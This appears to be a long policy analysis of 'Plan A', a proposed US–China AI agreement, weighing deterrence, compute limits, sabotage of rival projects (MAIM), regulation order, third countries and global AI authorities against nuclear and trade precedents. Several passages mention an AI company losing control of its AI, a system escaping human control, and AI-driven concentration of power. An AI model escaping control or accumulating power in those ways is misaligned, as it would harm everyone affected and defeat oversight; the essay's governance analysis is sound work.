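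Kokotajlo says the high cost of breaking the agreement would deter countries from doing it. It probably would in a dispute over tariffs, but governments accept much larger losses in a war. In 2022 Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union, its best customer, to weaken European support for Ukraine. The following year Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, made its first annual loss in more than two decades, and Europe continued to support Ukraine.

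Judging by the reserves in Plan A, the United States would often have less to fear than China from losing the new compute, because it would return to a much larger lead. But the immediate damage could be worse in the United States if American companies had automated more of the economy by then. When signing in 2029, neither country could be sure which of them would depend more on that compute in 2035.

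More members would make deterrence even harder. Suppose Europe catches up and builds some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither the United States nor China could then stop a European intelligence explosion on its own. Davidson worries that China and Europe could even carry one out together, and that the United States could not destroy enough of their compute to prevent it.

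### Limiting compute instead

Davidson would prevent computing power from accumulating by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could start building again, but construction takes years, so the members would not have to rely on a threat that they might not carry out. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own version. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* guesses that tight limits on compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

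Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with this variant, but he preferred the original for several reasons, one being that governments can destroy a data centre but cannot undo the invention of a new method. He also suspects that new methods are more dangerous than extra chips, because a larger version of a familiar model is less likely to break existing safety techniques than a model that works in a new way.

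Spare compute could also make safer methods practical. Suppose a model that reasons in readable language needs ten times as much compute as one that reasons in neuralese. Companies can make up the difference in a year or two if compute is growing quickly, but if governments have frozen it, choosing the readable model slows the work tenfold. A freeze would also give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A popular.

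Better methods would reach covert projects more easily than chips would. Davidson would tighten security, encourage methods that work only with very large numbers of chips, and design software that runs badly on hardware outside declared data centres. Full research transparency would work against this, since most of the methods would be published. His approach therefore seems to fit better with confidential inspection.

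He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but would start by limiting compute because that choice is easier to reverse. If the new methods proved too dangerous, governments could allow more data centres later, but they would struggle to get rid of trillions of dollars' worth of data centres once companies had built them. He notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its exports. This is a good argument about chips, but it doesn't address Kokotajlo's point that a dangerous method can't be undiscovered. For deterrence alone, limiting compute looks better, because the members would lose less by leaving a threat unused.

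### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments could also threaten one another's AI projects without signing an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that aggressively tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a training run to attacking a data centre.

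*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* separates this argument's prediction that states will sabotage rival projects, because they cannot risk losing, from its recommendation that governments prepare to do so effectively. Preparing would mean building up the necessary agencies, planning attacks in advance and telling rivals what would provoke each step. According to the argument, if nobody can build superintelligence alone, countries will have to develop AI on terms that the others can accept.

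Threatening sabotage has an advantage over threatening to destroy compute, because a government that ruins a single foreign training run does not automatically lose its own data centres. It might therefore act against a danger that was serious but far from certain. It might also be able to deny responsibility for the attack.

Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 did more damage but left inspectors unable to find much of the uranium. A saboteur who destroyed an AI training run might similarly leave behind a copy of the model, or researchers who know how to train another.

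The target would also be on the rival's territory, which brings back the danger of war that Plan A is meant to avoid by moving data centres abroad. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls the approach unrealistic and warns that the AI race already gives countries more reason to strike first at a competitor's AI infrastructure. It recommends making AI systems harder to attack. If every country did this, surprise attacks would become less tempting, but so would the sabotage meant to restrain a reckless project.

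*5 Plan A Scenarios* describes MAIM, one of the alternatives to Plan A, as a simple understanding that each side may take strong action if the other seems to be moving towards superintelligence. MAIM would require less negotiation than Plan A and wouldn't put foreign code in anyone's chips. Without inspections, though, governments would have to rely on satellite pictures and spies to judge what another country is doing. They might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and a government that had done nothing wrong would have no agreed way to prove it before being attacked.

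## Would governments join, and what happens to those outside?

A government would join if it expected to do better under the agreement than in a race. The United States has the stronger AI companies, so it would give up more by slowing down. China would have to admit foreign inspectors, and its leaders may not expect to lose a race if there is no agreement.

### The American case

President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. That may be true of criminals who use a Chinese model to break into American computers, but a lead offers no protection if an American company loses control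 of its own AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such a loss of control is more likely than not in a race.

A lead over China also would not protect Americans from their own AI companies. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could take over most jobs with models whose values they choose in private. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could then swing an election without anyone noticing. He also thinks the lead makes war more likely, because a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to fight while it still can.

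These dangers give the American public a reason to want an agreement, but the people running the leading companies would lose power under one, and *AI 2040* predicts they would strongly oppose it. Congress is also divided. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

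### The Chinese case

In Plan A, China signs because the United States would otherwise reach superintelligence first and dominate China. The critic who called the plan half a deal doubts that Chinese leaders will reason this way. China would have to stay behind, the gap (now perhaps eight months) would have to be large enough to be decisive, and Chinese leaders would have to recognise this in time. If each condition had a 60% chance of being met given the ones before it, there would be only about a 22% chance that China had this motive.

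The critic added that China leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity generation, and that a rising power with those strengths might see no need for one of the most invasive deals in history. Kokotajlo accepted that his argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country that is falling behind usually does.

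The next table uses invented values to show what each government's decision depends on. Winning the race is worth 100, a catastrophe 0 and a successful agreement 70. If the risk of catastrophe under Plan A is 15%, as Kokotajlo estimates, joining is worth about 60.

| Government | Its chance of winning | Value of coming second | Value of racing without a catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe in a race that makes joining better |
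|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, confident of winning** | 80% | 10 | 82 | Above 27% |
| **China, afraid of being left behind** | 20% | 10 | 28 | Any |
| **China, content to come second** | 20% | 70 | 76 | Above 22% |
| **Either country, unsure who would win** | 50% | 10 | 55 | Any |

If China is behind but its leaders think second place is tolerable, they would behave much like the leaders of a confident United States. If they disliked inspections so much that they valued the agreement at only 50, they would join only if they thought a race carried more than a 44% risk of catastrophe.

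The last row suggests that two evenly matched countries should find it easy to agree, but only if both admit they might lose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. If American leaders are also sure of keeping their lead, both governments may prefer to race.

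Chinese leaders say they want to cooperate on AI. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for more dialogue on AI and objected to treating technology as a security matter. Neither man proposed slowing AI down or letting foreigners inspect it.

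Access to chips might attract China more than warnings about superintelligence. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop American export controls from escalating. But selling China more chips would shrink the compute advantage that Plan A lets the United States keep. China may also want American chips less than it did. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China is trying to build its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

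### What the two governments have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

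*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and China announced an AI dialogue. Trump said Xi seemed to like the new name, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

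The incident channel belongs to the least revealing level of disclosure, since neither country sees the other's AI research. It also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and assign technical staff to handle them. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

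Holding the dialogue within the trade talks lets the same officials offer concessions on tariffs, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade quarrels. The current truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

#### November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out modest aims for the next round of US-China talks. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a more ambitious agenda in its preview, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calling for the two governments to define a major AI risk, set deadlines for reporting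 incidents and agree on the consequences for failing to report one.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents met anyway, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes.

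The new agreement would go further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks contains it. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. An officer who approved a hundred AI-chosen targets in a minute would arguably satisfy the rule.

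The United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can manage at present, though he sees some value in talks that build confidence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

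#### Trump's refusal to slow AI

Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

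A decentralised agreement might survive Trump's objection to globalist regulation, because American officials would still regulate American companies. Shared testing methods and incident reports would probably be moderate enough to survive it too. A deal meant to slow AI down would not, so Plan A could go ahead only if Trump changed his mind or, as in the scenario, a successor was willing to sign.

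### Negotiate first or regulate first?

In *AI 2040*, the United States negotiates before it regulates. Kokotajlo now prefers regulating first, having largely accepted criticism from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

If the United States waited for China to agree before regulating its own AI companies, China would have a veto over American safety rules. The US government has a reason to ban a training method that might kill Americans, whatever China does. The usual objection is that China would take the lead, but how soon it could depends on how strict the rules are and how much Chinese companies learn from American companies.

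Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. Kokotajlo guesses that his proposed limit on research computing would slow American progress by 25% to 50%. The table shows how long the lead would then last.

| American slowdown | If Chinese progress owes nothing to American progress | If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress |
|---|---|---|
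| **25%** | 32 months | 64 months |
| **50%** | 16 months | 32 months |
| **Complete stop** | 8 months | 16 months |

Each figure is eight months divided by both the slowdown and the share of Chinese progress that does not depend on the United States. The right-hand column probably overstates how long the lead would last, because Chinese companies would have less left to copy as they caught up. Even so, the United States could adopt moderate rules for a year or more without losing its lead, though stopping completely on its own would be much riskier.

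Regulating first would also build much of what an agreement needs. American officials would learn to judge training methods, and companies would get used to reporting incidents, which Triolo considers a condition for the US–China channel. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the US–China dialogue turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could write these requirements into its own law. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, thinks his state could go first because Washington may move slowly.

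The United States has more to bargain with if it negotiates before slowing its own AI companies. Once it has slowed them, it can no longer offer that to China in return for inspections, and China has less reason to fear being left behind. American rules also do not reveal Chinese projects or hidden chips.

Cold War governments tried taking the first step in nuclear arms control, with mixed results. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, but he already wanted to cut his arsenal, and his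 country was breaking up. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed them.

The United States could combine the two routes by passing a moderate limit now and a stricter one that takes effect only if China adopts it too. The European Union made a similar promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, or by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. Those countries did not do enough to trigger the higher target, but the 20% cut went ahead. This is a reasonable model for AI, as long as the first limit is worth having on its own.

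### What other countries could demand

An agreement between the United States and China would affect countries that had little part in writing it. Those countries' influence would depend on what the two powers needed from them.

| Countries | What the large powers would need | What they could demand | Likely voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makers of chips and chip-making machines** | Production records, factory inspections and control over sales | Security promises, payment for lost sales, a vote on production limits | Strong on chips, weaker on training methods |
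| **Hosts of foreign data centres** | Land, electricity and entry for inspectors | Taxes, some of the compute, research records | Strong while the chips are new |
| **Countries with neither** | A refusal to shelter companies that leave the agreement | Affordable AI services, incident warnings, help with safety | Weak |

#### Chipmaking countries

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Either country could in principle disrupt the world's supply of AI chips, but they have often followed the United States. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan announced wider restrictions. Under an agreement, supplier countries like these could ask for a formal vote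 on such limits, and for compensation if a cap on compute reduced their companies' sales.

TSMC gives Taiwan the most to bargain with, but Taiwan has the weakest legal position. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would object if Taiwan signed as a state. There are precedents for working around this. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors still visit its reactor sites even though it lost its membership in the agency in the early 1970s.

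Taiwan's leaders might still refuse. Many Taiwanese believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them from invasion, and a cap on chip production would weaken that protection. They might also fear that the United States would concede Taiwan's interests to China in exchange for an agreement. Global Times reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan could reasonably ask for a security promise before it let inspectors into TSMC.

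#### Countries that host foreign data centres

American export rules already force some of these countries to choose between customers. A Malaysian data centre that wants Nvidia's newest chips may have to turn away Chinese companies that want to rent them, and Malaysia had no vote on the rule. An agreement could give its government a say in who uses the chips, along with the duty to regulate and inspect them.

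The bargaining power of a country hosting foreign-owned data centres would change over time. In the 1970s several oil-producing countries took over fields that foreign companies had developed, since the companies could not move the wells. A government could seize a data centre in the same way, but chips age much faster than oil fields. Suppose it seized 5% of the world's compute and nobody sold it any more chips. If the stock elsewhere kept doubling every seven months, its share would fall to about half a per cent in two years.

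#### Countries with neither

Most countries have no large data centres and make no advanced chips, and China is courting them. In July Xi encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own AI abilities, warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

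Plan A would ban releasing the weights of advanced models, so China would have to withdraw much of what it is offering. Countries that had expected to run these models on their own computers would have to rent access from companies abroad. They could fairly ask for guaranteed, reasonably priced service that a foreign government could not cut off during an unrelated dispute.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept these promises. An AI agreement would be easier to defend if it stated exactly how much compute or service the poorer members would receive each year.

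Smaller countries would probably get little say in which training methods to forbid, since neither large power is likely to let them break ties. Kokotajlo thinks several governments sharing power, some of them democratic, would still be far better than one global dictator.

### Companies that move outside the agreement

Shipowners have long escaped strict rules by registering their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones, wherever they were registered. An AI company could likewise move its headquarters to a non-member country. Members could then refuse to let it sell to their citizens until inspectors had seen how it trained its models.

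That would deter a company that needed customers, but not one that hoped to build superintelligence before its money ran out. Members would have to deny such a company what it needed for training:

- **Chips.** Taking 100,000 chips abroad would require an export licence, and members could refuse it.
- **Rented compute.** Cloud companies in member countries could check who was renting large numbers of chips and what for.
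- **Model weights.** Members could treat sending the weights abroad as a serious crime, though a thief might get them out anyway.
- **Staff.** In 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and some engineers left their jobs. Members could apply a similar rule to AI researchers, but people who had already emigrated might ignore it.

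Training methods would be the hardest thing to withhold, especially under full research transparency.

Members could also pressure the country that took the company in, using the trade restrictions that Trager and his colleagues propose. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Governments that wanted to keep buying them had a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. The protocol also funded poorer countries' switch to safer chemicals. An AI agreement could likewise reward members with chips and services.

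Pressure of this kind works poorly on a large country that others want as a partner. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008, after American lobbying, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to allow nuclear trade with India anyway.

China would be even harder to isolate because it designs and makes its own AI chips. If it refused to join, the members could try to slow it down by continuing the export controls the United States already uses. But they could not make Chinese companies obey the rules, and each month they would have to decide whether to keep obeying the rules themselves.

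## Would a single global authority do better?

People who call for a global AI authority can mean any of three different bodies. An inspectorate visits data centres and reports what it finds. A licensing body decides which projects may go ahead. A joint project builds the most advanced AI itself, usually on condition that nobody else does.

Only the licensing body and the joint project are global authorities in the sense used here. An inspectorate can't forbid anything, so a decentralised agreement could have one too. The popular comparison with nuclear power obscures this difference, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly inspects. It can't refuse a nuclear plant a licence or shut one down. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three of OpenAI's founders have called for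 a body like the IAEA to regulate advanced AI.

### From national pledges to central control

The loosest proposals let each government set its own targets. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, models hers on the 2015 Paris climate agreement in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). Governments would make voluntary commitments, update them regularly and press one another to do more. Because trust is weak, she would add features from nuclear control, including mandatory incident reports and independent tests of dangerous systems. Political bodies would impose consequences, which she does not specify, on governments that ignored their commitments.

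The Paris climate agreement imposes no consequences on countries that miss deadlines or withdraw, and its record suggests that an AI agreement would need them. Only about a dozen of its nearly 200 members met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and the United States has left it twice.

Kerry and colleagues would rely on a network of safety institutes, standards bodies, regional groups and UN forums. They compare this network to the internet, which works without a central governing body and can route traffic around a failure. Several institutions working on the same problem would be natural experiments, and some would succeed where others failed. The network is a sensible way to develop tests and standards, but it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous training run. Kerry and colleagues also admit that engineers had to add much of the internet's security afterwards.

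A decentralised agreement is stricter than either, because members can object to a particular project and penalise the country hosting it. Certifying national regulators would centralise power a little more, and the last two proposals on the line would go much further.

#### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) divide the work of halting dangerous AI development between a common body and the member states.

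| Task | Common body | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting limits** | A council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement | Pass laws against forbidden training and research |
| **Approving projects** | Approves and monitors medium-sized training runs | Prevent larger ones |
| **Finding chips** | Coordinates the search | Send their police and intelligence agencies to look |
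| **Checking data centres** | Coordinates inspections | The United States and China also make their own checks |
| **Punishing breaches** | Helps members share evidence | Impose sanctions and, if necessary, disable the hardware |

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would need no approval. At half their top speed, sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Someone could therefore secretly carry out a run in the middle range, but could hardly complete an illegal one.

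A fixed limit also means officials don't have to judge whether a very large project is safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody could make that judgement today, not even an international standards body. But the limit will become outdated as training methods improve, so a technical body could tighten it immediately if waiting would be dangerous. According to MIRI, such a change would last 30 days unless the council objected.

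The institute's researchers also helped with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft gives a common agency more formal powers. Companies would give the agency their training code before a medium-sized run and could start if it did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. It could also order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

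In one of the two drafts, the council has only two members, the United States and China. If they disagree, it can deadlock, leaving them to bargain as they would without it. The treaty's council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions need a simple majority and no member has a veto, so the other members could outvote either country.

#### One organisation with most of the compute

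In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

A pooled-compute organisation could gather most frontier chips at a few remote sites, develop models there and let member countries use them for approved purposes. Any group of, say, 30% of the members could switch the chips off to stop the organisation from abusing its position. Powerful states would also keep the ability to bomb the sites, which is one reason to build them far from cities.

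A global authority might begin with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s. Its High Authority could give binding orders to coal and steel companies, including those of France and West Germany, which had recently been at war. But even this unusually powerful body could not act when important members disliked its plan. In 1959, when cheap oil and imported coal had left Europe with a large coal surplus, the High Authority asked national ministers to let it impose production limits, and they refused.

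A joint project could also have fewer members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized "bridge powers" could build frontier models together. By its estimate, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries combined, including 5% in the European Union. Such a project might make its members less dependent on American companies, but it would add a competitor to the race unless it joined a wider agreement.

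### How the designs compare

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that governments have managed to set each system up.

| Test | Decentralised agreement | Licensing body | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistent rules** | Weak, because hosts can be lenient | Strong on paper | Strong |
| **Speed of decision** | Fast at home, slow in disputes | Fast if nobody has a veto | Fast inside the project |
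| **Quality of judgement** | Several views, but any host can make a fatal mistake | One view for everyone | Fewer projects to judge, but the builder judges itself |
| **Resistance to cheating** | Inspectors must learn what chips are doing | Similar, but easier under a simple ban | Outside projects are easy to recognise, but secrets leak |
| **Concentration of power** | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |
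| **Acceptability to states** | Low | Lower | Lowest |

#### Consistent rules

With a single licensing body, companies could not move to a country with a more lenient regulator. There is good evidence from banking that local regulators are more lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Both applied the same rules, but federal examiners downgraded the banks almost twice as often. State officials may be more lenient because they worry more about the local economy, as a national government would worry about its own AI industry.

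Those federal supervisors did the examining themselves, whereas the draft agreements leave much of the policing to member states. A government could therefore accept the common rules and then avoid looking for breaches. To stop host countries from being lenient, the common body would need its own staff in every important data centre, with the right to see everything.

A common rule could also be weak everywhere. Kerry and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to cooperate most closely on AI, and larger groups to agree on less. If the United States, China and forty others had to agree on one licensing standard, the strictest of them might have to accept a weaker standard than it would have chosen at home, unless it had the right to keep tougher rules for its own companies.

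#### Speed of decision

A licensing body with a clear voting rule could settle disputes that Plan A leaves two presidents to resolve by phone. The 15-seat council, for example, would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on changes to the technical rules, and then vote. That would be far quicker than months of trade threats, and every government would know the procedure before signing.

After a vote to shut down the chips, however, the common body would still have to ask the host country's officials to do it, unless it had its own police or remote controls. A national regulator that was willing to act could do so immediately. A central decision therefore saves the most time when the host is hesitating and helps little if the host refuses.

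The IAEA's handling of Iran shows how long the remaining steps can take. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The agency's board of 35 governments formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. The inspectors had found serious problems long before then, but the decision to punish Iran belonged to governments that disagreed about what to do.

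A joint project could stop its own training run in minutes, but its larger decisions might be very slow. In 2006 the United States, China, Russia, the EU and three other members agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They hoped to start it in 2016, but the plan announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034. A delay like that would be harmless, or even welcome, if nobody else were building advanced AI. If a rival were building it, the members would be tempted to leave and race on their own.

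#### Quality of judgement

Having fewer regulators would not by itself lower the risk of a fatal mistake. In the earlier example, five national regulators together had about a 40% chance of approving a catastrophic project within ten years. A single licensing body would have the same chance if it reviewed the same projects and was just as likely to misjudge each one. The risk would fall only if the central staff were better at the job or refused more projects.

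A joint project could reduce the risk further by replacing five projects with one. If that one project had a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the risk over ten years would be about 10%. It might also take more care because it would have no competitors. But the same organisation would build the AI and decide whether it was safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974.

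The case for several regulators is that they won't all make the same mistake. West Germany allowed the sale of the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many other countries followed. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety evidence and never approved the drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in perhaps 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. A global drug regulator that made the same decision as West Germany would have exposed the United States as well.

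Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was enough to protect Americans because the drug did harm only where people took it. If one careless regulator approved an AI system that then escaped human control, the system could harm people everywhere, including in countries whose regulators had rejected it. Kerry and colleagues' comparison with the internet, where spare routes help messages get through, fails for the same reason. Additional regulators help only if each has some power to stop a project that another has approved.

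#### Resistance to cheating

The best argument for central ownership dates from March 1946, when an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. The committee wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Any country that opened its own mine or enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

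The hardest part of verifying a decentralised AI agreement is finding out what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. If only one organisation could legally own a large cluster, inspectors who found one owned by anyone else could establish a violation without knowing what it was computing.

The advantage would shrink if the economy needed far more AI than a few shared sites could provide. Members would then want large data centres of their own to run AI, and inspectors would again have to check that nobody used them for training. Hidden chips would also be no easier to find in a world with one legal project. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a large weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the inspected ones.

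A joint project might even supply cheaters with the technology they need. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up together. He took its centrifuge designs home, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. A joint AI project would bring together researchers from rival countries to work with the best methods in the world, and they could take those methods home more easily than Khan took the centrifuge designs.

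#### Concentration of power

A global body that can only forbid AI projects already has a lot of power, and one that owns the strongest AI could have far more. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that whoever controls AI systems will control nearly everything as those systems take over the economy and the armed forces, which is why Plan A favours broad diffusion. A project with many member governments would still have only one set of models, and nobody else could match the power of whoever took control of it.

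Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a leading AI project could become a world government in practice, even if no one intended it to. It argues that a private company is less likely to do so than a national project or a group of governments, because the company's own government starts with much more force and can monitor the company. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* gives as its best guess, though a very uncertain one, that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The article does not consider a project that includes China. Including China would remove one reason to race, but it would also remove the main outside power that could resist the project.

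The 30% switch-off rule offers some protection against a majority turning the organisation against the other members. In an organisation with 40 members, any 12 could stop the chips. But the same 12 could also threaten to stop the chips unless they got more compute or money. Raising the threshold would make this blackmail harder, but also make it harder to stop a real abuse.

A licensing council would be less valuable to control, but governments might still try to capture it. Each country in the International Whaling Commission has one vote, however small it is. A Japanese official said in 2001 that his country used foreign aid as a major tool for winning votes there, and in 2006 the pro-whaling side won a symbolic resolution by 33 to 32. In the 15-seat AI council, eight votes would be enough for most decisions. A large power that already had two allies among the permanent members would need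 only five of the ten elected seats.

One weakness of decentralisation is that national governments would gain power over their citizens. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who has worked for the British government, objects that taking power away from AI companies doesn't help much if the state gets it instead. He adds that the plan's monitoring would catch countries that broke the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that presidents can already take control of companies or block their products, and that published research would at least let outsiders see what they were doing. It calls the plan the "polycentric, competitive version of AI governance".

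That reply is fair as a comparison with a joint project, but it is weaker if the governments cooperate against everyone else. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that they could agree to drop any limit on their own power, not just the privacy rules. Two governments with separate regulators would still have to keep trusting each other, whereas the leaders of a single project would already control everything they needed.

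#### Acceptability to states

The United States offered to put nuclear technology under central control in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of Acheson and Lilienthal's plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous work and license the rest. No country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system was working.

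The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, because the United States and its friends then had a majority in the UN. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

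Stalin was already determined to have a bomb, so he might have rejected a more generous plan too. Still, the episode shows that a trailing country fears having to open its territory and stop its own work while the leader keeps its advantage for an unspecified time. China, which has a fifth of America's compute, could raise the same objection to a licensing body that froze every country's AI at its current level, or to a joint project on American soil. The United States would also have to let other countries decide what its most valuable companies could do.

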